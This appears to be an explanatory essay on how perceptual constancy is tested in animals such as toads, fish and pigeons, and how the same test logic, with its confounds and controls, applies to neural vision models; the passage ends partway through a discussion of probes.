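# What invariance tests reveal about the representations of neural vision models

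## What a constancy test is and what it is meant to show

Perceptual constancy is the ability to see a thing's size, shape or colour as steady while its image changes. When a car drives away down a straight road, its image shrinks to about half the height each time its distance doubles, but a person at the roadside goes on judging it to be the same size. Cohen, in *Perceptual Constancy*, gives an example for colour, a plain ceramic cup standing partly in shadow. The light from the shaded part is quite different from the light from the rest, yet in some ordinary sense the whole cup still looks one colour.

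The proximal stimulus is the pattern that reaches the eye or, for a computer model, the pixels it receives. A distal property is a property of the object itself, such as its height in centimetres or the share of light that its surface reflects. A constancy test changes the proximal stimulus while the distal property stays fixed, and records whether the response also stays the same. Biologists have run such tests on goldfish, honeybees and amphibians, which cannot report what they see, and researchers now run them on neural networks. Interpreting a pass is often much harder than running the test.

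### Why one image fits many scenes

If the image fixed the property, constancy would be easy. It doesn't, and for size the reason is one line of geometry. The height of an image depends on the visual angle, which is the angle between the line from the eye to the top of the thing and the line from the eye to its bottom:

visual angle = 2 arctan(size / (2 × distance))

Visual angle depends only on the ratio of size to distance. A car 1.5 metres high at a distance of 10 metres has a visual angle of about 8.6 degrees, as does a toy car 15 centimetres high at 1 metre or a bus 3 metres high at 20 metres. The angle alone can't distinguish the three, but the angle and the distance together determine the size. A system with size constancy therefore needs a cue to distance or to size itself. Cohen lists several candidates in people: the angle between the two eyes, the difference between their two images,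 the way texture looks smoother farther away, and memory of how big familiar things are.

For colour, the relation is a multiplication:

light reaching the eye = illumination × surface reflectance, at each wavelength

Reflectance is the fraction of incoming light that a surface sends back. At a single wavelength, a dark surface that reflects 20% of 100 units of light sends back 20 units, and so does a pale surface that reflects 80% of 25 units. Because the light sent back depends on the illumination as well as the reflectance, a sheet of white paper sends reddish light to the eye at sunset and bluish light on a cloudy day, an example given in *Spectral Sharpening of Color Sensors*.

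The eye then reduces the spectrum to three numbers, one for each kind of cone cell. *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* (Morimoto, 2024) gives the example of a surface that looks purple in white light. Under an orange lamp, the long-, middle- and short-wavelength cones respond at 1.00, 0.79 and 0.72. Under a bluish lamp, they respond at 0.49, 0.48 and 1.00. Countless combinations of lamp and surface would produce either set of numbers, so a white figurine in warm light and a warm-coloured figurine in white light can look identical at any one point.

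Colour is actually worse off than size. Knowing the distance settles the size, but knowing the illumination does not settle the surface colour. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* points out that the problem has no unique answer even when both lights, the one in the scene and the one used as a standard, are fully known. Two surfaces can produce the same three cone responses under one light and different responses under another. (Physically different inputs that a given system treats as the same are metamers.)

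In practice, people can judge surface colours well enough when the light changes because the world is fairly regular. Morimoto compares 1,576 surface colours under a warm and a cool daylight and finds that, for each kind of cone, the responses under the two lights fall almost on a straight line, so a simple rescaling undoes most of the change. The rescaling works because daylight and natural surfaces have smooth spectra, and it breaks down for invented surfaces with extreme spectra. A network trained on images could learn the same regularities, but it could also learn others that hold only in its training images.

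### Constancy, invariance and equivariance

A response shows constancy if it stays matched to a property of the thing seen while the image of that thing changes. It shows invariance if it does not change when the input changes in a given way, for whatever reason. Constancy also requires the response to change when the property does, though people often use the two words interchangeably. For example, the reading on a bathroom scale jammed at 70 kilograms is invariant to shoes and coats, but it has no constancy for body weight because it would also be 70 for a child.

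Equivariance is a response that changes in a regular, predictable way when the input changes in a given way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, put this in a formula. Write φ(x) for the list of numbers that a system computes from image x, and gx for the image after some change g, such as a mirror flip. The system is equivariant to g if there is a map M, the same for every image, such that

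φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x)

A representation is equivariant to an image transformation if some map M converts the representation of any image into that of the transformed image. Invariance is the special case where M changes nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi also want M to be simple. This matters because some M exists whenever the image can be rebuilt from its representation, so the existence of M alone shows little. Raw pixels are equivariant to a mirror flip, but nobody would say they show constancy.

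Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compare a layer's response to an image with its response to the rotated image. Under their assumptions, a score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but a score of 1 does not prove it, and a high score does not establish which rule connects the two responses. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, point out that checking only whether a model's final answer is stable cannot distinguish lost information from information that the model has kept in another form. In an image classifier, they found that equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. A network's measured invariance therefore depends a lot on which layer is tested.

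A claim of constancy in people also has to name the response it is about. Cohen objects to the textbook definition of constancy as an unchanged response, since anyone looking at the cup can see where the shadow begins. He cites an experiment by Arend and Reeves in which people adjusted a patch under one light to match a patch under another. They made large changes when told to match hue and saturation, but very small ones when told to make the patch look "cut from the same piece of paper".

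### What a neural vision model is

A neural vision model is a calculation that turns the numbers in an image into other numbers. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) describes one small enough to explain in full. Its input is an image of 128 by 128 pixels with three values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers. These pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive. Each unit in the first three layers takes in only a patch of the image, called its receptive field. The next two layers have 250 units each, and each of these units takes in the whole image. The last layer has one unit for each of 1,600 standard colour samples, and the model's answer is the sample whose unit is most active.

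The outputs of the layers along the way are the model's features. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The designers choose a training objective, which is a score for how wrong the output is, and a program adjusts the weights over many images to bring that score down. Here the objective was to name the surface colour of an object under hundreds of different natural lights. The lights often shifted the colour in the image by more than the difference between neighbouring samples, so a network that went by image colour alone would do badly. Constancy was part of the task, which is unusual. Most of the models that people test had some other objective:

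- An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to name what is in them.
- A self-supervised encoder learns without labels. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or video into features. As *Back to the Feature* (2026) explains, the widely used DINO encoders cut the image into small patches and learn to give consistent features to different crops of one picture. Other encoders learn by filling in hidden patches. In *DINOv3* (2025), the researchers freeze the encoder and read its features with probes, small classifiers or regressions trained on top.
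- A video encoder does this for clips. The one in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained on a dataset with over a million hours of video, predicting its own features for the hidden parts of a clip. VideoMAE, which *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) compares with it, predicts the missing pixels.
- A vision-language model takes images or video and answers in words. It usually joins an encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, stress that the encoder determines what visual information is available to the language model. If the encoder drops every clue to distance, the language model can still say how big a car is, but only from what it has read about cars.

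The training objective gives some hint of which invariances to expect, but does not guarantee them. An encoder trained to give matching features to altered copies of a picture can do so by dropping whatever differs between them, and *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) describes this kind of training as discarding information specific to the alteration. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) note in *PoseBench* that many objectives encourage invariance to changes related to pose, the way an object is turned, but the features of the 31 models they tested still carried information about pose, to very different degrees.

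### What an unchanged response can mean

In a constancy test, researchers change the image and, if the system's response stays the same, infer that the system tracks a property of what is shown. A system tracks a property if its response varies reliably with that property over a stated range of conditions. Tracking is only one of at least three possible explanations for an unchanged response.

The network may instead track a correlate, something that usually goes along with the property. For size, an obvious correlate is the type of object. A unit that responds to cars will keep responding at the same level as a car drives away, and because most cars are about the same height, the unit will appear to represent size.

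A network's response may also stay the same because the network doesn't register the changed feature at all. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on video encoders for self-driving cars, favours predicting features over predicting pixels partly because the encoder can then ignore shadows and weather. That may well be good for driving, but if an encoder ignored brightness altogether, its response wouldn't change when a shadow fell on a white van or when a grey van replaced it.

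Further changes can pull these explanations apart. Suppose a unit's response to a car 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away is the baseline:

| What the unit follows | Same car at 20 m | 3 m bus at 20 m (same image height as the baseline) | Double-size replica of the car at 20 m (same image as the baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image height | changes | same | same |
| Size of the thing | same | changes | changes |
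| Kind of thing | same | changes | same |
| None of these | same | same | same |

A test that only moves the car cannot distinguish between the last three rows. The replica must also be shown in a scene with visible distance cues, because without them no system could tell it from the original.

Real tests are messier than this, because the tester has to think of a correlate before controlling for it. In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) show how easily a correlate can enter a test unnoticed. They trained a network to estimate reflectance in computer-drawn scenes and had it match two grey patches under different lighting. They scored the matches with a constancy index, which is 0 when the response follows the proximal stimulus and 1 when it follows the distal property. People averaged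 0.32 on these rather artificial scenes, and the network averaged 0.79. A network of the same design, trained and tested on images from a ray-tracing program, reached 0.97.

Part of this nearly perfect score may come from the fine grain that ray tracing leaves in the picture, which is heavier in shadow and so reveals the lighting. In a control condition, the researchers removed every other clue to the lighting. People scored 0.00, while the network scored 0.07, which is small but reliably above zero. This is good evidence that the network used the grain, but we can't tell how much of the 0.97 came from the grain, since the two drawing programs also simulate light differently in other ways. The researchers recommend that every such test include a condition where success should be impossible.

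The network trained without grain relied mostly on shading and shadows, which are correlates of the lighting, just as grain is. Because an image never determines reflectance, every visual system, including human vision, has to rely on correlates. Some hold more widely than others. Shadows go with dimmer light almost everywhere, while this kind of grain does so only in ray-traced pictures. The claim that a network tracks reflectance is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions under which this holds.

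Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* and had the same problem. They ask whether the models have "functional" constancy, which they describe as genuine invariance to physical transformations, or merely "correlational" constancy, a byproduct of the training data. The question is useful, but it leaves out models that don't detect the transformation at all. Such a model would be invariant to the transformation, so it would fit their description of functional constancy quite well.

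The choice between these explanations matters most when someone names a unit or feature. Someone who calls a unit "size" is predicting how it will respond to objects and scenes that nobody has tested. If the unit actually tracks object category, a robot that uses it to set its grip will handle ordinary cups correctly but misjudge a doll's cup. An engineer who increases the unit's activation to make a model treat an object as larger may find that the model treats it as a different kind of object. The label "colour" can fail as soon as a model is used outside the laboratory, because ordinary photographs lack the grain of ray-traced images. Flachot and colleagues warn that networks trained on ray-traced images may do worse on ordinary photographs.

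## How constancy is tested in animals

A constancy test on an animal has to start from something the animal does, such as turning towards a beetle. Almost the same logic applies to testing neural networks, and researchers can make many of the same mistakes.

### Building the test

Some animals can be tested using a response they make without training. A hungry toad turns towards its prey, approaches, fixates it and snaps, as *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (1987) describes in detail. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, count only the opening turns, because a toad rarely turns towards something that doesn't look like prey. Such a response can't be a by-product of training, but it does depend on the animal's state. Male toads stop catching prey in the spring mating season, so a male that ignores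 a dummy worm then may still have seen it.

If no natural response fits, the researcher trains one, usually by giving food for choosing one target over another. This works for almost any property, but the animal may learn any rule that gets it fed. In an old experiment by Bowman and Sutherland, goldfish learned to tell a W from a V. The fish's errors suggested that they were comparing the number of points in the top half of each figure, according to DeLong, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Visual perception of rotated chromatic and achromatic 3D stimuli in goldfish*.

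Once the response is reliable, the researcher changes the viewing conditions, such as the distance, lighting or angle, and removes cues that would let the animal succeed without using the property being tested. DeLong and colleagues trained goldfish to tell a plastic frog from a plastic turtle, then tested six of them with the models turned to new angles. The frog was yellow and red and the turtle was green, black and grey, so a fish could have recognised either one from any side by colour alone. The researchers painted both models black for a later experiment.

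Karl von Frisch faced the same worry about a century ago when he wanted to show that honeybees see colour. A bee that saw only brightness could still learn to land on a blue card if no other card was equally bright. He therefore put the coloured card among many shades of grey, one of which matched its brightness (Song and Lee, 2018, *Toward a Mechanistic Understanding of Color Vision in Insects*), and the bees still found it.

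Researchers design the last, decisive trials so that an animal responding to the object itself will choose differently from one responding to its retinal image. An animal that gets food only for the "right" choice can learn the answer during these trials, so some researchers give no food and others reward every choice.

### The size test in numbers

Suppose a fish gets food for choosing a 2 cm wide disc over 1 cm and 4 cm discs, all 20 cm away. At that distance, the 2 cm disc subtends a visual angle of about 5.7 degrees. The fish could have learned to choose either the width or the angle, and the training doesn't show which.

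Now move everything back to 40 cm. The 2 cm disc subtends only about 2.9 degrees, and the 4 cm disc subtends 5.7. A fish that follows the image should switch to the 4 cm disc, and a fish with size constancy should stay with the 2 cm disc. But a fish that had trained only against the larger disc might have learned to pick whichever image is smaller, and it would also choose the 2 cm disc. Other pairs can catch this rule and another simple one, picking the nearer disc:

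| Test pair | Follows size in cm | Follows visual angle | Picks the smaller image | Picks the nearer disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm and 4 cm, both at 40 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 2 cm | no preference |
| 2 cm at 20 cm and 4 cm at 40 cm | 2 cm | no preference | no preference | 2 cm |
| 1 cm at 20 cm and 2 cm at 40 cm | 2 cm | no preference | no preference | 1 cm |

Only a fish that chooses by size would pick the 2 cm disc in all three rows. A fish that prefers the farther disc would pick it in the last row but not in the one above.

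Animals rarely show complete constancy or none at all, so a constancy index is useful. Among discs shown at 40 cm, a 4 cm disc perfectly matches the original disc's image size, and a 2 cm disc perfectly matches its physical size. If the fish can choose among many discs at that distance and prefers one 2.5 cm wide, the index is (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2) = 0.75.

A fish with no size constancy could pass the test by swimming closer before it chooses. If it swims from 40 cm to 20 cm away, the 2 cm disc again subtends 5.7 degrees. The experimenter therefore has to record the choice at a known distance.

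### Toads, frogs and the "bug detector"

Ewert and colleagues moved black stripes past 20 common toads at a distance of 7 cm. When a stripe moved lengthways, like a worm, the toads readily turned towards it. When the same stripe moved standing on end, which the researchers call an "antiworm", the toads turned less and less as the stripe got longer. The stripe's area and darkness were the same in both orientations, so neither can explain the preference. The preference persists when researchers change the distance, the speed, the direction of travel or whether the stripe is darker or lighter than its background.

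This finding concerns shape and movement and doesn't by itself show size constancy. For evidence of that, Ewert and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, including work by David Ingle and by Ewert and Gebauer, in which toads catching prey responded to its absolute size.

The researchers then compared the toads' behaviour with recordings from six classes of nerve cell in the eye and brain. For worms, the activity of every class had a correlation of 0.9 with the behaviour. If the researchers had shown only worms, they could have called any of the six classes a prey detector. For antiworms, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and only one class, in the optic tectum, part of the midbrain, reached 0.9 for both. Even those cells also responded to other stimuli, though they responded more strongly to worms.

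The toads' behaviour depended on size in millimetres, but the activity of these cells depended on visual angle. Ewert and colleagues had no data on where or how a toad's brain converts visual angle into size. The recordings came from paralysed animals, and paralysis might remove a cue to distance, such as the effort of focusing the eye, so the cells may behave differently in a toad that is free to move. Still, the whole animal's size constancy doesn't show that these cells have it. It is similarly easy to credit a single layer of a network with an invariance that has been shown only for the whole network.

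Size constancy can also develop late. A 1979 study by Ewert and Burghagen, listed in Ewert's bibliography *Original Papers on Toad Vision*, found that midwife toads judged prey mainly by visual angle about two weeks after metamorphosis, though they showed some tendency to judge distant prey by absolute size. About six months later, they took distance into account and judged prey by absolute size. Ewert and Burghagen thought that the ability need not depend on learning or experience, since growth of the eyes and brain could produce this change.

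In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) put a frog's eye at the centre of an aluminium hemisphere and used magnets to slide objects across the inner surface while they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. They found four main kinds of fibre and were most interested in the "net convexity detector", which responds when a small dark object moves into its part of the visual field and keeps responding if the object stops there. It also responds to the corner of a dark square, but not to a long straight edge.

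The best-known demonstration used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass. Waving it in front of the eye produced no response. The fibre responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together, so it was responding to movement relative to the background. Dimming the light about 300-fold made little difference.

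The researchers wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and the phrase "bug detector" stuck. They named each kind of fibre after the quality that excited it most, and the features that excited this one add up to a good description of a bug within reach. They did not find that the fibre responds only to bugs, and their stimuli were discs and squares. A frog will leap at any small moving object, such as a dangling piece of meat, and it will starve surrounded by insects that don't move.

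The experiment also couldn't have shown size constancy. Every point on the hemisphere was about 18 cm from the eye, so an object's size and visual angle always varied together. At that distance, an object 3 degrees wide is about 9 mm across, a plausible size for a bug. A 50 cm crow has nearly the same visual angle at 10 metres, but the experiment didn't include any large, distant objects like that.

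The fibres also lack lightness constancy, even though their response is invariant to the lighting. As long as the object's edge is sharp, the response hardly depends on how much darker the object is than its background. The response is therefore largely invariant to the object's own shade, which a response with lightness constancy would have to follow. We can't tell from the recordings whether the state of the frog's or toad's brain is about a bug or merely a small dark moving thing.

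### Size in fish, pigeons and mantises

Fish have repeatedly passed tests of size constancy. *What can fish brains tell us about visual perception?* (Rosa Salva, Sovrano and Vallortigara, 2014) lists four sets of experiments on ray-finned fish, the group that includes goldfish and archerfish. The task is especially hard for archerfish, which use jets of water to shoot down insects above the surface. Light bends as it enters the water, so the image depends on the fish's position as well as on the insect's height. Schuster and colleagues nevertheless trained archerfish to pick out targets by their actual size from varying positions.

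Researchers can also reverse the test by keeping the image the same and changing its apparent distance. An animal that corrects for distance should then misjudge size in a predictable way. In the corridor illusion, two identical shapes lie on a drawing of a corridor, and people see the one that seems farther away as larger. Hataji, Kuroshima and Fujita (2020), in *Dynamic Corridor Illusion in Pigeons*, tested six pigeons for this illusion. The birds learned to peck one icon for the three smaller sizes of a white circle and another for the three larger sizes. During training, the circle always appeared at the same height on the corridor. On test trials, the researchers moved it slightly up or down and rewarded either answer.

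When the circle was higher, and so looked farther away, the pigeons classified it as "large" more often. The boundary between "small" and "large" differed between the two positions by about 17% of its trained value. Size constancy predicts this mistake, which people also make. But a higher circle also lies among smaller squares of the corridor grid, so a pigeon with no sense of depth could make the same mistake by comparing the circle with the lines around it. Moving the circle up and down on a blank screen would rule out an effect of height alone, but it wouldn't show whether the pigeons used depth or this comparison.

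Hataji and colleagues also set two distance cues against each other. They made the corridor and the circle swing from side to side, with the nearer parts moving faster, as they appear to when an observer moves. They then varied the circle's height and the width of its swing separately, so that on some trials its height suggested it was far away while its speed suggested it was near. The birds relied on height, the pictorial cue, as did six people given a similar task. In the birds, the effect of speed was small and not statistically significant. This shows that speed mattered less than height, but with only six birds, it's not strong evidence that speed had no effect.

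An animal may judge distance well and still not use it to judge size. Nityananda (2015) showed praying mantises virtual prey in a 3D cinema for insects, varying image size and simulated distance independently. The mantises struck most often when the difference between the images in their two eyes implied a distance of 2.5 cm, so they were using that cue. If they had combined it with image size, they should have preferred prey of the same physical size at every simulated distance, but they did not. A distance signal in a system is therefore poor evidence that the system has size constancy.

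### Colour in insects and fish

A test on a nocturnal hawkmoth comes closest to the ideal design. Song and Lee describe how researchers trained one group of moths to choose green under white light and another to choose turquoise, then switched to yellow light. Under yellow light, the turquoise sample affected the moths' light receptors in almost the same way as the green sample had under white light. A moth that had memorised the receptor signal for green should therefore have chosen turquoise, but both groups kept choosing the colour they had learned.

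Honeybees, butterflies and blowflies also have colour constancy, according to Song and Lee, and so do goldfish, according to Rosa Salva and colleagues. In some cases the explanation may be simple. If yellow light floods the whole scene, the receptors most sensitive to it become less responsive, which removes part of the yellow from everything in view without the animal having to estimate the colour of the light. In the goldfish's retina, a network of cells keeps the ratios between the signals of the three kinds of cone fairly stable when the light changes. These retinal mechanisms mostly compare neighbouring areas, and Rosa Salva and colleagues argue that they can't account for all of colour constancy, which also draws on distant parts of the scene. It is still unclear where in the fish's brain the remaining processing happens.

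Illusions can test how animals perceive colour as well as size. Simpson, Marshall and Cheney (2016), in *Coral reef fish perceive lightness illusions*, used a picture of a coloured cube with one side in shadow. Two of its tiles are physically identical, but to a person the one in shadow looks orange and the one in bright light looks brown. The researchers trained four triggerfish to peck a truly orange square and four to peck a truly brown one, then showed all eight the cube without giving food.

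Because the tiles send the same light to the eye, a fish that ignored the surroundings would have no reason to prefer either. The fish trained on brown preferred the tile that looks brown to us (p = 0.04). The fish trained on orange tended to prefer the tile that looks orange, but not clearly enough to rule out chance (p = 0.11).

When the researchers lightened the shadow, which weakens the illusion for people, the orange-trained fish dropped to chance on the two weakest versions. The brown-trained fish kept choosing the "brown" tile however light the shadow was, which counts against the idea that the illusion was guiding them. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the fish see the illusion much as people do, which is plausible but seems a bit strong for these results. Even if they are right, the fish may be responding to the contrast between a tile and its neighbours without registering a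 shadow. Simpson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which guppies and butterflies were susceptible to brightness illusions.

### Location and motion

For location, the proximal stimulus is a position on the retina and the distal property is a place in the world. A frog has to convert the first into the second every time it snaps at a fly. *Prey orienting in frogs* reports that the frog's movement depends on which part of the retina the prey stimulates, how far away the prey is, and probably the frog's posture.

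*Frogs use retinal elevation as a cue to distance* identifies one source of the distance signal. Prey on the ground appears lower in the visual field when it is closer, so a frog that knows the height of its own eyes can work out the distance:

distance = eye height / tan(angle below the horizontal)

When the researchers raised the frogs' eyes above their normal height, the frogs snapped short of their prey, as if their eyes were still about 3 cm above the ground. For example, prey 10 cm away from eyes at a height of 5 cm lies about 27 degrees below the horizontal. A frog that assumes a height of 3 cm would judge prey at that angle to be only 6 cm away. The assumption normally works well because a sitting frog's eyes are usually about that high, and the experiment revealed it only by changing their height. The frogs did use other cues when prey was close to the ground plane they assumed.

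*The visual challenges of short-range navigation in teleost fish* (Newport and Burt de Perera, 2026) describes an experiment in which shell-dwelling cichlids swam from their home shell to a reward along an L-shaped route. The experimenters then moved the fish and took the shell away. Several fish swam straight to where the shell would have been, which suggests that they had kept track of their own movements, an ability that has not been shown in any other fish species. Others seemed to use different strategies. In another experiment, goldfish learned to reach a fixed place in a T-shaped maze and could still find it after the experimenters rotated the maze, presumably by using landmarks in the room.

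Fish can also judge how far they have swum from the way the scene streams past them, though not very precisely. Goldfish that had learned to swim 70 cm averaged 73 cm, with a standard deviation of about 17 cm. Triggerfish seem to base their estimate on the number of light-dark changes they pass. Newport and Burt de Perera point out that this count, unlike the visual distance estimates of bees and people, doesn't depend on how far away the pattern is. But it does depend on how fine the pattern is, so a triggerfish swimming over narrower stripes should stop too soon. An experimenter who varied only the fish's height would miss this effect of stripe width, which is also irrelevant to the distance swum.

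There is less evidence on motion. Lettvin and colleagues' photograph shows that some fibres in the frog's eye respond to an object moving against its background but not to movement of the whole scene. Rosa Salva and colleagues report that zebrafish larvae follow a moving pattern the same way whether it is defined by differences in brightness or only by differences in contrast or texture. Medaka fish also spend more time near dots that move like a swimming medaka than near dots that move rigidly.

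These experiments all involve some kind of invariance, but none tests speed constancy. A beetle that crawls across the line of sight at 10 cm per second moves through about 29 degrees per second when it is 20 cm away, but only about 14 when it is 40 cm away. To test for speed constancy, a researcher would have to train an animal on one speed and then change the distance, as in the size test. The toad experiments can't show whether toads have speed constancy, because Ewert and colleagues specified the stripes' speed in degrees per second and showed them at a single distance.

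### Chicks and artificial agents with the same upbringing

When an animal and a network perform differently, most comparisons can't show whether the learner or its experience is responsible, because the animal has had a lifetime of seeing and the network has been trained on photographs. Justin Wood's group deals with this by controlling everything that a newly hatched chick sees. The chick grows up in a chamber whose walls are display screens, where it sees a single virtual object and becomes attached to it. The researchers later show that object from a new angle on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another, and record which one the chick stays near. The chicks are not trained with food. DeLong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that chicks can recognise an object from new angles after seeing it from only one.

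Because the chamber is simple, researchers can rebuild it in a video game engine and give a network much the same visual experience. Pandey, Wood and Wood did this in their 2023 paper *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They recorded the views of an artificial agent moving through the virtual chamber and trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on them. The networks learned without labels, using the fact that views close together in time usually show the same thing. They then recognised the object from new angles, as the chicks had, so this kind of constancy doesn't require millions of varied photographs. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers tested the networks' recognition with probes trained on labelled images, whereas the chicks showed theirs by walking to a screen.

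Real and artificial chicks no longer matched when the background changed. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024), chicks saw one object rotating in front of one background and later recognised it on new backgrounds and from new angles. Artificial chicks raised and tested in a virtual copy of the chamber did not, whichever of several learning algorithms controlled them. The object had always appeared with the same background, and the artificial chicks learned the two together. The real chicks treated object and background as separate, although they had no more evidence for this than the artificial chicks had.

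## How to build a constancy test for a network

The artificial chicks had learned an object and its background as a single thing, and this came to light only because the researchers moved the object somewhere new. In most ways, networks are easier to test than chicks. They don't get tired or wander off, and a researcher can read the activity of every unit. But someone who can measure everything can also find almost any result somewhere, so it helps to work in a fixed order:

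1. Write down the rival properties that the response might follow.
2. Make images in which those properties come apart.
3. Choose where in the model to read the response.
4. Choose the controls.
5. Fix the score, and what counts as a pass, before running anything.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an encoder tracks the true width of a wooden box on a table. The encoder's response might instead follow the box's width in the image, its distance, how low it sits in the picture, or how much of the table it hides.

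Brunswik (1956), in *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, shows how to measure whether such properties vary independently. When someone compares two lines at the same distance, true length and image length have a correlation of 1.00. In Brunswik's size-constancy design, an 80 mm standard stands 2 metres away and the comparison objects stand 8 metres away, so the two measures are almost uncorrelated across the display. A tester can compute the same correlations for a set of images before giving them to a model.

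A regression can then estimate what each property contributes by itself, but only for the properties on the list. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) gives an example from brain imaging in which a rival explanation came up only later. One region responds more to faces than to other objects, so researchers named it the fusiform face area. But people are experts at faces, and the region also responded when car experts looked at cars and bird-watchers looked at birds.

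### Choosing the images

Rendered scenes give the most control. The tester knows the true width, distance and lighting, and can double a box's size and distance together so that its image stays the same. In their lightness test, Flachot and colleagues crossed five light intensities with three shades of one patch and 41 shades of another, which would be very hard to do with real paint and lamps. But rendered scenes can look unnatural. Theirs had only matte surfaces, simple shapes and sharp shadows, and they suspect that this partly explains why people showed so little constancy in them. A low score may therefore be due to the images as much as to the model.

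Rendering also makes it easy to remove cues, but removing only one at a time can hide a cue's importance. Brunswik reports an experiment by Holaday in which people judged the size of cubes in a large hall. They scored 0.88 on a constancy index whether they used both eyes or one. When they looked at dim squares in a darkroom with their heads held still, they scored 0.67 with two eyes and 0.15 with one. The second eye mattered a lot once the other cues were gone, so a tester should remove cues in combination as well as singly.

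Photographs have natural textures and lighting, but editing them leaves traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the features of 47 encoders to detect how each image had been processed. For some encoders trained to match pictures with captions, the probes identified the level of compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time, although people often can't see these differences. If a tester enlarges the box in a photograph, an encoder might respond to traces of the resizing and not to the larger box. One precaution is to cut out, resize and restore the box in the unchanged photographs too, and then save every picture with the same settings.

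Even unedited photographs have this problem. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so camera settings are a clue to what a picture shows. Focal length also changes how large things appear, so leaving it uncontrolled could distort a size test.

Simple shapes, such as black squares on a white background, contain few unintended cues that a network could use to pass the test. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) answer the complaint that such images are unfair to networks by pointing out that people respond sensibly to them, often without having seen them before. That's a fair reply if the aim is to compare networks with people. But a network trained only on photographs could fail on line drawings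 for reasons unrelated to constancy, so a failure is harder to interpret than a pass. A lone square also lacks the distance cues that a size test needs. It is safer to use at least two kinds of image and check whether the result holds for both.

### Reading the response

The model's output is the most direct readout. Flachot and colleagues had people adjust one patch until it matched another. A network can't do this, so they ran it on the whole series of images and found the shade at which its output was equal for the two patches. This let them compare people and the network on the same scale. Such a result supports a claim about the whole system under the tested conditions, but not about any layer inside it. Many models also have no suitable output. For example, a classifier that names objects doesn't output a width.

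Testers then turn to the features. The features of one image form a vector, a list of numbers, and the distance between two vectors measures how differently the model responds to two images. Jacob and colleagues turned a dozen findings about human and monkey vision into comparisons of two distances, mostly scored with an index of this form:

(d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

For the box, d₁ could be the distance between the features for a 2 cm box 20 cm away and a 4 cm box 40 cm away, which produce images of the same size. d₂ could be the distance between the features for the 4 cm box at 20 cm and at 40 cm. Both pairs involve the same change of viewing distance, so a positive index means the features separate the images more by true size than by image size. Jacob and colleagues used this kind of index to test whether the image classifier VGG-16 was sensitive to three-dimensional shape. People find two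 differently oriented cuboids easier to tell apart than flat patterns with the same difference in their lines, but the network's index was near zero or negative at every layer.

Feature distance adds up every difference between two images, relevant or not. Ramos and colleagues found that 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the CLIP encoder came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone), compared with 54% in DINOv2.

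A network can also rely on a property that barely affects the distances. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to identify an easy property and a hard one, both without error. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the features and the hard one for about 5%. If category is easy and size is hard, a distance measure could miss size even when the network computes it correctly.

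The tuning curve of a single unit plots its response against one property. For the box, the tester would draw one curve at 20 cm and another at 40 cm. If the unit responds most to a 3 cm box at both distances, it may be responding to the box's actual size, but if its peak moves from 3 cm to 6 cm, it is responding to the box's size in the image. The result applies only to that unit and the tested range of boxes. Among several thousand units, some will look constant by chance, so the tester should choose the unit using one set of images and draw its curves using another. The tester also shouldn't name a unit after whatever excites it most. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, even the units that carried the hard property mostly responded more to the easy one.

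A similarity matrix records how similar the features of each pair of images are. Researchers use these matrices to compare networks with each other or with brains. They are useful for describing how a set of features is arranged, but are weak evidence about what a network can do. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* with four units whose preferred directions lie 90 degrees apart on a circle. Rotating all four preferences by the same angle loses no information, because an adjusted readout still recovers every direction exactly, but it can change the similarity between two stimuli 90 degrees apart from 0 to 0.5.

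Matching tables can also be misleading, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Similar images tend to produce similar features even in untrained networks, so two networks' tables can match merely because the networks received the same pictures.

### Available information and used information

A probe for the box test would be a regression trained to predict width from the features. If it works on new images, the features contain information about width, but the model may not use it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the features may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

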